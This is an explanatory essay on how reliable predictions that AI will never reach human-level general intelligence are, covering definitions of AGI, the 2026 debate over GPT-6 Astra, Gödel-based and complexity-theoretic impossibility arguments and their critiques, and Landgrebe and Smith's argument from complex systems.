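# How reliable are predictions that AI will never reach human-level general intelligence, and can policy be built on them?

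## What does it mean to say that AI will never reach human-level intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across most cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, such as a chess program or a spam filter, does only one job. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build AGI, and some of their leaders expect it within a few years. Others, including mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists, believe no machine will ever reach it. Governments sometimes plan as though these sceptics were right, often without stating the assumption. Whether that is safe depends partly on what the prediction means, and people who say AI will "never" reach human-level intelligence mean several different things.

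Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a little-noticed 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same term independently in the early 2000s. He and his colleagues were working on a book about machines that could handle many kinds of problem, and they wanted a name that would set these machines apart from programs that learned a single task.

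### What counts as human level

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of human-level intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a machine with a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from August 2025, scored 57 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind also list ten abilities, but they require a machine to match the median adult on every one, so strength in mathematics cannot make up for a poor memory.

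The main surveys of AI researchers use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a higher bar than AGI because the machines must be able to do every task and be cheaper than people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, also give an older and looser definition, under which a machine only has to carry out most professions as well as a typical human. The wording greatly affects the forecasts. When one survey asked about "full automation of labor" instead of HLMI, the median date was 69 years later.

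People can disagree about whether a single system is AGI, as they did over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", without defining the term. He had said much the same about earlier systems on a podcast in March, when the host's test was whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought it could, and added that the test didn't require the company to stay that valuable. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, compared Astra with a well-educated adult and concluded that it was not AGI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

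Test scores do not settle the dispute. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs a well-known series of AI tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small games without instructions, which players have to work out by trying things. About 500 members of the public played the games first to set a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored up to 99.9 percent with software that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and that it used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. When it could carry forward only its own written notes, it scored 62.7 percent. ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI even at the higher score, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike the real world.

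The answer changes again under the economic definition in OpenAI's charter. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* sets that definition beside Astra's scores of 59.3 percent on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on one that involves automating whole workflows. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, nonetheless told reporters "I think we're there", according to The Next Web (2026). Analysts at the consultancy Forrester classed the model as an early form of AGI that needs close supervision, while the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, found the published evidence insufficient. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* compares these verdicts and cautions that nobody has published a comparable test of Astra for some abilities, which does not show that it lacks them.

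Huang's post is weak evidence, since Nvidia sold the chips on which OpenAI trained the model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also had a point when he replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". But sceptics can also choose odd tests for AGI. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten things an AGI should be able to do, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several items on the list look more like superintelligence.

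### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who doubts that human-level AI is coming may be making any of three claims.

An *impossibility claim* is the claim that no machine will ever reach human-level general intelligence by any method. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make this claim, arguing that the human mind is too complex to model mathematically.

A *timeline claim* is a claim that human-level AI will or will not arrive by a stated date. Halperin comes close to making one. He forecasts that the next five years will resemble the dot-com boom, only faster and harder, and will not bring a "singularity", the point at which AI would push economic growth far outside its historical range.

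A *method claim* is a claim that a particular approach will not produce human-level AI. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, said at Davos in January 2026 that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence (reported in Fortune, 2026). Large language models, or LLMs, are neural networks that learn to predict text, and most leading AI systems are built around them. But LeCun also said, in a talk that Columbia Engineering wrote up, that human-level intelligence in machines is possible.

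A planner who hears LeCun's claim about language models and concludes that human-level AI is not coming has overlooked every other method. Suppose an official is 80 percent sure that language models will still fall short of human level in 2040, and so puts the chance of no human-level AI by then at 80 percent. If some other approach has a 30 percent chance of reaching human level by 2040 when language models fall short, the chance of no human-level AI is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. These figures are invented, but treating a claim about one method as a claim about all methods never understates the chance of no human-level AI, and usually overstates it.

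Missed deadlines can cause a similar confusion. If someone forecast AGI for 2025 and it failed to appear, that is evidence against the forecaster and perhaps against short timelines, but very weak evidence about whether AGI is possible at all. It is also a mistake to infer timing from possibility. If a supposed proof of impossibility is refuted, planners have one less reason to think human-level AI is impossible, but they have learned nothing about whether it is five years away or fifty.

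Even two timeline claims may not be about the same event. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from the dates when people use it widely and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. Halperin's forecast is about the economy, so a labour ministry might reasonably plan around it. An agency that defends computer networks could not, because a dangerous capability can do harm well before most firms adopt it. In RAND's 2024 planning exercises, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

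### Why anyone says "never"

Arguments for "never" rest on five different grounds, and they differ in how permanent a limit they would establish if they worked.

Some people argue from mathematics. They cite Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns what formal systems can prove, or, like Iris van Rooij and colleagues, results about how quickly the computing time for a problem can grow. A sound proof of this sort would apply to every future engineer, regardless of funding. Others, including Landgrebe and Smith, argue from the nature of mind and body. The computer scientist Peter Denning, also in this group, stresses human know-how that nobody can write down for a machine. Such an argument may rule out human-level intelligence in digital computers but not in some other kind of machine.

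Physical or economic limits might also stop AI short of human level, because chips, electricity, data or money could run out first. Sarma and colleagues list a technical plateau, computing bottlenecks and tighter credit among the possible causes of another "AI winter", a period of slow progress and reduced activity in the field. Winters have ended before, and a cheaper chip or a better algorithm could end the next one. The fourth ground is human choice, since governments might ban the technology or the public might refuse it. A "never" that depends on a ban holds only while the ban is in force everywhere.

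The "Chinese room" argument does not belong on this list, although people often put it there. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who reads no Chinese, follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of them. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Philosophers have disputed the argument ever since. For planning, the important point is that the argument assumes the answers are already good. If Searle is right, a machine might understand nothing and still draft contracts or find security flaws as well as any person.

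Nearly all current definitions of AGI are about performance, so Searle's conclusion does not rule out a machine meeting them. An early definition by Ben Goertzel, Legg's collaborator on the book, did include "a reasonable degree of self-understanding". Whether machines can be conscious may matter a lot for how people ought to treat them, but it does not directly affect whether they can take over a job.

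### Is "general intelligence" a coherent idea?

The fifth ground for saying that AI will never reach general intelligence is that there is no such thing to reach. The mildest version of this objection is that the term is vague. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that "AGI" has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the people selling it. They cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. But anyone can avoid this vagueness by stating a precise claim.

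LeCun holds that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to us only because we consider only the problems we can imagine. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect", The Decoder reported. But if LeCun is right, a machine could match humans without being general, which hardly makes the task harder. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, reject AGI as a goal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) and propose instead an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. A government that took their rejection of AGI as a reason to stop preparing would badly misjudge what they have in mind.

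The most careful version of the objection is based on the uneven abilities of AI systems. A system may write code like an expert and fail at elementary physical reasoning, and there is no agreed way to combine such abilities into one measure. According to this argument, AI therefore has no single level of ability that could rise to the human level, so the question of when AGI will arrive has no answer.

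*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues in mathematical terms that a claim about AGI makes sense only relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, memory and computing power. Without these, the claim is "not false but undefined". The paper then summarizes a machine's performance in two ways, as its average score over the tasks and as the highest score that it reaches or beats on all but a permitted share of them.

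A made-up example shows how much the score depends on this choice. A machine matches humans on eight of ten equally common tasks (a score of 1 each) and fails completely on the other two (a score of 0). Its average is 0.8. By the other method, the same machine scores 1 if it may fail on a fifth of the tasks, but 0 if it may fail on only a tenth.

Sarma and colleagues accept that abilities are jagged but argue that AGI remains a coherent idea if it is defined as performing *all* tasks at human expert level. An uneven machine has then simply not passed the human baseline everywhere yet. In the made-up case, this definition means permitting no failures. They concede that unevenness makes progress hard to judge. A system ahead of humans in 80 percent of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the remaining 20 percent.

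The reply works, but someone still has to say what "all tasks" covers and which humans set the standard. Majumdar is right that people differ too much for "human level" to settle this by itself. DeepMind's researchers choose adults with at least a secondary education as their reference group, and a planner can list the tasks on which a particular policy depends. The incoherence view is also a difficult basis for policy, because if "AGI will arrive" has no meaning, then "AGI will never arrive" has none either and cannot reassure anybody.

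### What it would take to show "never"

The claim that AI will never reach human-level intelligence covers every machine that anyone could build, at any date from now on. A single success would refute it, but no number of failures can prove it, because the next machine might succeed. If many well-funded teams fail for the same reason, it makes sense to grow more confident that the obstacle is real, but certainty would take a proof that covered every possible method. Refuting the claim also requires agreement on what would count as a success. People do not agree on that yet, which is why Huang could announce one in September 2026 without settling the matter.

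Most planners need to know only whether human-level AI will arrive within their planning period. For a ministry with a programme that runs to 2040, the relevant claim is "not before 2040". This claim is at least as probable as "never", because it is also true if human-level AI never arrives, and it can be checked in 2040. The two probabilities differ by the chance that human-level AI arrives in 2040 or later, which the ministry can mostly ignore. A pension fund with payments due in 2080 cannot ignore that chance, and it needs a much stronger argument before it assumes that machines will stay below human level.

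## Do Gödel's theorem or complexity theory prove that machines must fall short?

Some people have tried to prove mathematically that no possible machine can match human intelligence. The best-known attempt starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Another, from 2024, uses complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. Both start from sound mathematics, but problems arise when they apply it to human beings.

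### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving other statements from them. The rules are exact enough that a machine can check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In the early twentieth century, some leading mathematicians hoped to find a consistent system that could settle every question about whole numbers.

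Kurt Gödel showed that this was impossible. He assigned a number to every statement and every proof, which turned facts about proofs into facts about numbers. For any system F that covers basic arithmetic, he could then construct a statement G that amounts to "F has no proof of G". If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.

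Adding G to F as a new axiom makes G provable, but the enlarged system has an unprovable statement of its own. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that the theorem shows minds are not machines. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Their versions differ in detail, but the core goes like this:

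1. Suppose a computer program could reproduce everything that human mathematicians can prove. Some formal system F would then prove exactly the same statements.
2. Mathematicians reason soundly, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true statement G that F cannot prove.
4. Mathematicians can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. They have therefore established something that F cannot prove, which contradicts the starting assumption. So no such program exists.

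Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, classes Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem as a claim that human-level ability is uncomputable, meaning that no computer could achieve it even with unlimited time. Penrose proposed that the brain uses some physical process that ordinary computers cannot imitate. If he is right, a machine that used the same process might still match us, so even a successful argument would rule out only digital computers.

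Most of the criticism targets steps 2 and 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, mathematicians would have to know that F, a complete description of their own reasoning, is consistent. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) describes this as a core objection to Lucas and Penrose: people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound. History gives some grounds for doubt. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be logical truths, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out that Frege's axioms led to a contradiction.

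Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their slips, and that what counts is what they would accept after careful thought. This helps with ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't show that the corrected reasoning is consistent, or that anyone could know it was. Nobody has written down the formal system F for a human being, and a mathematician shown the right F might not recognise it. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew a weaker conclusion from Gödel's theorem, roughly that if we are machines, we may be unable to find out which ones.

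The argument also wrongly treats a machine as a formal system that never asserts anything false. A program can follow its instructions perfectly and still print false statements, as a language model does when it gets a sum wrong. It can also make a guess, test it and revise it, much as mathematicians do. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit what such a fallible machine can assert, so it gives no reason to think the machine must do worse than a fallible human.

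### Turing's answer

Alan Turing had already addressed this argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), eleven years before Lucas's article. He listed "the mathematical objection" among the reasons people might give for denying that machines can think. He accepted the mathematics, and had proved a closely related theorem himself in 1936. He agreed that for any particular machine, there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer.

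He replied that nobody had shown the human mind to be free of similar limits, and that people give wrong answers too often to feel very superior when a machine gives one. He added that no single question defeats all machines, so a person who catches out one machine has beaten only that one, and another might easily answer the same question.

That last point is still the best short answer to Lucas. He compares a fixed machine with a human who can reason about it from outside, but a second machine could do that too.

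### Accuracy and trust

Panigrahy and Sharan use Gödel's method to prove a narrower result, that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. They define these properties for a system whose task is to work out whether computer programs always stop running. The system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may reply "don't know". It is *trusted* if some group of people assume it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every case for which a human has a provably correct solution.

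The proof constructs a program, Q, based on the AI system, A. Q takes as input a program P and a record of A's work on P. If the record is genuine and ends with A certifying that P always stops, Q runs P on the same input and then returns something different from P's output. Otherwise Q stops at once. If A is accurate, Q always stops, because it only runs programs that A has correctly certified.

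But A can never certify that Q always stops. If it did, someone could give Q its own code and the record of that certification, and Q would have to return an output different from the one it returns. So people who trust A can prove that Q always stops, but A cannot.

The theorem is correct, but it sets a very high bar for human-level reasoning, because a system falls short if it fails on a single contrived program. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases, and they do not claim to separate human reasoning from AI in general. The people in the proof also have an advantage unrelated to being human, because they are allowed to assume that A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan show that extending A to handle Q produces a new system with another program it cannot handle, but a second AI system that trusted A could give the same short proof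 about Q as the humans do.

The limit remains even if the system can give probabilities and abstain. In another of their theorems, the system must always finish running, and whenever it answers, its estimate of the probability that a program will stop must be within 0.25 of the true value. For any such system, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 0.99 but on which the system must abstain. Probably no person could meet that standard for every possible program either.

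Majumdar proves a related theorem about tests for AGI, which he defines relative to a stated set of tasks and resources. No computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. An AI could not reliably certify itself as an AGI either. The theorem rules out an infallible test for regulators, but it doesn't show that AGI cannot exist. Programmers can write chess programs that never make an illegal move, even though no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever make one.

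### The Ingenia theorem

Complexity theory is the study of what computers can do in a reasonable time. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n². They call it intractable if no method does, for example because even the fastest takes about 2ⁿ steps. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 steps, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take a computer performing a billion steps a second some 40 trillion years.

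Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that creating human-like AI from data is intractable. They are willing to grant that human thought is a form of computation, and they accept that a program with human-like behaviour exists in principle, but they claim that nobody could find it in practice. Landgrebe and Smith, who defend their impossibility claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), do not grant that human thought is a form of computation.

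They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia's data contain no errors, and any method of machine learning is available, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The data come from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the things that humans might do in them. Ingenia can draw examples from D and has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, for an algorithm A that behaves roughly as humans do. The paper names this problem AI-by-Learning. With a probability of at least δ(n), Ingenia's method must produce an algorithm that satisfies

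Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn from D, and n is the number of bits needed to describe it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the subset that a human might display in s. The left side is the probability that A does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random choice would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat random choice. Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be small, but neither can shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

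This requirement is very weak. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and humans might display 10 of them, so that a random choice is human-like 1 percent of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², the algorithm has to be human-like only 1.01 percent of the time. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to find such an algorithm on every attempt.

To show that the task is nevertheless intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a more artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, each example consists of a string of n bits, x, and a single bit, y. There is also a size limit k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

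- Some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x perfectly.
- No program of size at most k predicts y correctly with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The added term soon becomes tiny, so in effect no program can do better than a coin toss.

The problem is to say which case holds. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proves that this is intractable if some standard assumptions are true, even though the cases are so far apart that it sounds easy. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for everything in NP, a huge class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for all of NP exists, which is the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

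Suppose someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by treating each x as a "situation" and each y as a "behaviour". They would run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best one. If it did noticeably better than a coin toss, the perfect program must exist. If it didn't, the perfect program very probably doesn't exist. This would take a reasonable amount of time, so Perfect-vs-Chance would be tractable. Since it isn't, AI-by-Learning cannot be tractable either.

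Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem. They conclude from it that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a substantial part of one such as language or reasoning. They argue that building the parts separately wouldn't avoid the problem, because engineers who could build and join the parts in a reasonable time would have a tractable way to build the whole. They say today's systems are "decoys" that seem human-like only because people haven't tested them hard enough.

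### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a serious gap in the proof, which uses D in two senses. Van Rooij and colleagues use D to mean the distribution of human behaviour when they describe AI-by-Learning, but let it be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw examples when they connect that problem to Perfect-vs-Chance. The connection needs a method that works on all these distributions, and their appendix requires the method to learn "regardless of the distribution". But Ingenia needs a method that works on just one of them.

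Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, a person's chess moves nearly always follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people look at have the regular structure of natural images. A method could exploit this structure to learn human behaviour even if it failed completely on the strange distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. So the theorem shows only that no efficient method can learn everything, which researchers have known in broad terms since the 1980s.

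Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument leads to false conclusions. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers train programs to recognise objects. If we replace human behaviour with ImageNet throughout, the mathematics stays the same, and we get a "proof" that no program can feasibly learn to classify the photographs. Programs have done so successfully since 2012. The argument applies just as well to sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is plainly easy to learn, so the problem with the proof can't be explained away by calling ImageNet a lucky success on an intractable problem.

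Van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is much too weak. He argues that it still allows data from cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so that a learner cannot feasibly recover the pattern, and that nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything comparable. The critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the Ingenia theorem.

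### Worst-case hardness

A problem is hard in the worst case if no efficient method can solve every instance, though many instances may still be easy. Guerzhoy illustrates this with satisfiability, or SAT, the task of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable in a logical formula makes the formula true. SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP. But if each condition in the formula involves at most two variables, as in "a or b", the instance is a 2-SAT problem, which a computer can solve quickly. If a is false, b must be true, and the computer can follow the chain of such consequences.

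It would therefore be a mistake to call a particular formula hard to solve just because SAT is hard in general. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues make the same mistake about human behaviour. They describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty of building human-like AI, since they gave Ingenia perfect data and a low bar for success. Those concessions make the task easier, but requiring a method that works on any distribution makes it harder, possibly much harder, so the result is not a lower bound.

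Theorems of this kind also describe how difficulty grows as n increases without limit, not how long a problem takes at the sizes that matter to people. The theorem is hard to reconcile with the performance of current AI, because its standard is only slightly better than chance. A random string of letters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, so a language model that usually writes a relevant English sentence does far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues say careful tests show that existing systems fail to meet even this low standard. Such tests may well show that the systems differ from humans, but a system can differ from humans and still meet the standard. The theorem's defenders can say that the failure appears in more complex situations, but then they need to show that it appears at a level of complexity humans can handle.

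Children are also hard to reconcile with the theorem, because they learn to behave like people within a few years, from limited and messy examples. Their brains start with a great deal of useful structure that engineers may not know how to reproduce, but the theorem is supposed to cover every method of learning, including one that starts with that structure.

Researchers have made much practical progress on problems that are hard in the worst case. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people would have expected if P equalled NP. The post also mentions AI's recent mathematical proofs, which Gödel's theorem did not prevent.

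### What a valid proof would need

Guerzhoy leaves open whether anyone can repair the Ingenia theorem. A valid version would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, so that the distribution D refers to what people do and not to any efficiently sampled data. Nobody has such a definition, and the proof would then have to show that D is intractable to learn.

They might try to do so by finding some part of human behaviour that is impossible to learn. People can carry out algorithms, including ones that scramble information, so perhaps the data contain examples that no learner could predict. But people usually do long calculations on paper, and the task may become easy if the data include the intermediate steps. If those steps are hidden, or the secret key used to encrypt a message is, the learner would fail, but so would any human who lacked the key. Guerzhoy therefore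 asks for evidence that the unlearnable part is of interest in itself.

A valid proof that AI cannot learn human-like behaviour would also have to show that no feasible learner has inductive biases that suit it. Inductive biases are built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. No learner is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, but the right bias can make an enormous difference on a particular problem. For example, convolutional networks, the type of program that first did well on ImageNet, detect the same local patterns in every part of an image, which suits photographs very well.

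Even a repaired theorem would show only that machines cannot learn to imitate people. Most definitions of AGI require something slightly different, which is that machines perform as well as people do. A machine can do a job as well as a person without doing it in the same way. Chess programs, for example, improved by playing against themselves and keeping what won, and their moves often look nothing like human ones.

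None of this proves that AGI is possible, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. Engineers may never find the right inductive biases. Guerzhoy also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

In the 2026 paper, however, Guerzhoy gives a reason to doubt some claims of intractability. Physical processes on Earth produced human beings, who use language. If producing such creatures is intractable for any physical process, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a reasonable argument against the view that human-level intelligence is too hard for any physical process to produce. It is much weaker as a guide to what engineers can do, because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and it did not have to learn human behaviour from examples.

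## Is human intelligence too complex or too embodied for a computer to reproduce?

Two of the arguments for a permanent limit on AI are based on what human beings are like. Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make one of them, and the computer scientist Peter Denning makes the other.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the second edition of a book from 2022, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They restated the case in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. In outline, it goes like this:

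1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Nobody can obtain a mathematical model of a complex system that is good enough to reproduce its behaviour.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a special sense, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can predict from explicit equations. A nuclear reactor is complicated, but Landgrebe and Smith (2024) class it as a logic system as long as it stays under control. They class the weather and living things as complex systems. They list seven properties of complex systems, including chaos (tiny differences at the start lead to large ones later), dependence on context, a constant supply of energy from outside, and a tendency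 to evolve new kinds of parts. The property they rely on most is non-ergodicity.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of the mind are possible. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they argue that a computer could emulate the mind only in the way that a forecast emulates the weather. They regard a language model as a partial model that gets syntax mostly right. They are strict materialists, so they do not think the mind has a non-physical ingredient that computers lack. They think faster computers wouldn't help because we lack a full model of the mind. Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a bigger revolution in mathematics than the invention of calculus.

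### Ergodicity

A process is ergodic if the average over a long time in one case equals the average over all possible cases. For a quantity X that changes over time, this means that

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞

The left side is the average of X along a single history up to time T, and E[X] is the average of X across all the histories that could have happened. In an idealised bottle of water at rest, for example, one molecule would eventually spend equal time in every part of the bottle, so you could learn where molecules are in general by watching that one for long enough. If the average along one history never settles down, or settles on a value other than E[X], the process is non-ergodic.

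Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so it shrinks by about 5 percent a round.

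Suppose many people start with $100. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, although three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,150, but the median player has 52 cents and about 86 percent of players have less than they started with. A few lucky players hold nearly all the money, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen to a particular player.

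Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning has a similar weakness. A learning program adjusts itself until it makes few errors on its training examples. Statistical theory gives some assurance that it will also do well on new cases, provided they come from the same distribution as the examples. That assurance is lost if the world keeps producing different kinds of situations. A program that had learned to forecast demand for office space from data up to 2019 would have done very badly in 2020. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life always produces such changes, so no sample of past behaviour can be adequate.

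The weakness is real, and engineers call it distribution shift, but a program without a guarantee may still do well. Some non-ergodic processes can also be modelled. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, and a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith respond that the example is too simple to generalise to real complex systems. But in 2024 they wrote that having even one of the seven properties makes a system complex. By that standard, the gamble is a complex system with an exact model. If organisms can't be modelled, the reason must be something more than non-ergodicity, and Landgrebe and Smith still have to show that it rules out every possible model.

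### The brain as proof of possibility

The most common reply to any claim that human-level AI is impossible is that human brains exist. They are physical objects with general intelligence, and evolution produced them without a mathematical model of anything. So the laws of physics evidently allow general intelligence. This doesn't show that a digital computer could have it, since Penrose may be right that brains do something computers cannot imitate.

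In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed a principle that would close this gap. It extends the Church–Turing thesis of the 1930s, which holds that an idealised computer can calculate anything a person can calculate by following a mechanical procedure. Deutsch's version, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. An ordinary computer cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems, so Deutsch introduced the idea of a universal quantum computer. If he is right and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could in principle simulate a brain.

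*Why machines will still not rule the world* gives three answers. One is that the principle is an unproved conjecture about physics, and that physics provides only incomplete models of nature. This is correct, so the principle cannot prove that AGI is possible. But to establish that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the principle is false, at least for brains.

Landgrebe and Smith also answer that a simulation needs the right equations and an exact description of the starting state. For a brain, that would mean describing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. Nobody can measure all that. This is their best answer, but it concedes a good deal. They say they do not claim that a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable if people knew the model, only that people can never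 obtain the model.

There is good evidence that copying brains is hard. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Researchers have mapped all the connections between the worm's neurons but still could not model its behaviour, as an anonymous reader pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023).

However, building AGI does not require copying anybody's brain. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, compares the problem to modelling hurricanes. Forecasters cannot build a model that predicts the minute a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, a machine could have human-level intelligence without matching any actual person. The measurement problem matters much more for people who hope to upload their own minds to a computer.

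Landgrebe and Smith's remaining answer is that even an exact simulation of one person's brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and could not predict what happens in an open environment. But the original brain can't predict that either. If the simulation could see, hear and respond as the person would, it could do any job the person could do.

### What neural networks can represent

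Another argument for AGI comes from the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and the team of Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. It covers simple neural networks of the form

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

The universal approximation theorem applies to neural networks that multiply their input by a table of numbers, add a constant to each result, apply a fixed non-linear function, and combine the results using a second table. It states that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, some network of this form matches the function to within any chosen margin of error over the whole region. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, it seems that a large enough network could produce it.

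Landgrebe and Smith point out three restrictions on the theorem. It establishes that a suitable network exists, but not that training on a finite set of examples will find it. It applies only within a bounded region, while real-world inputs keep falling outside it. It also assumes a stable function to approximate, and they deny that human behaviour follows one.

They are right that the theorem gives little reason to expect AGI. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, and nobody takes this as a sign that polynomials will achieve general intelligence.

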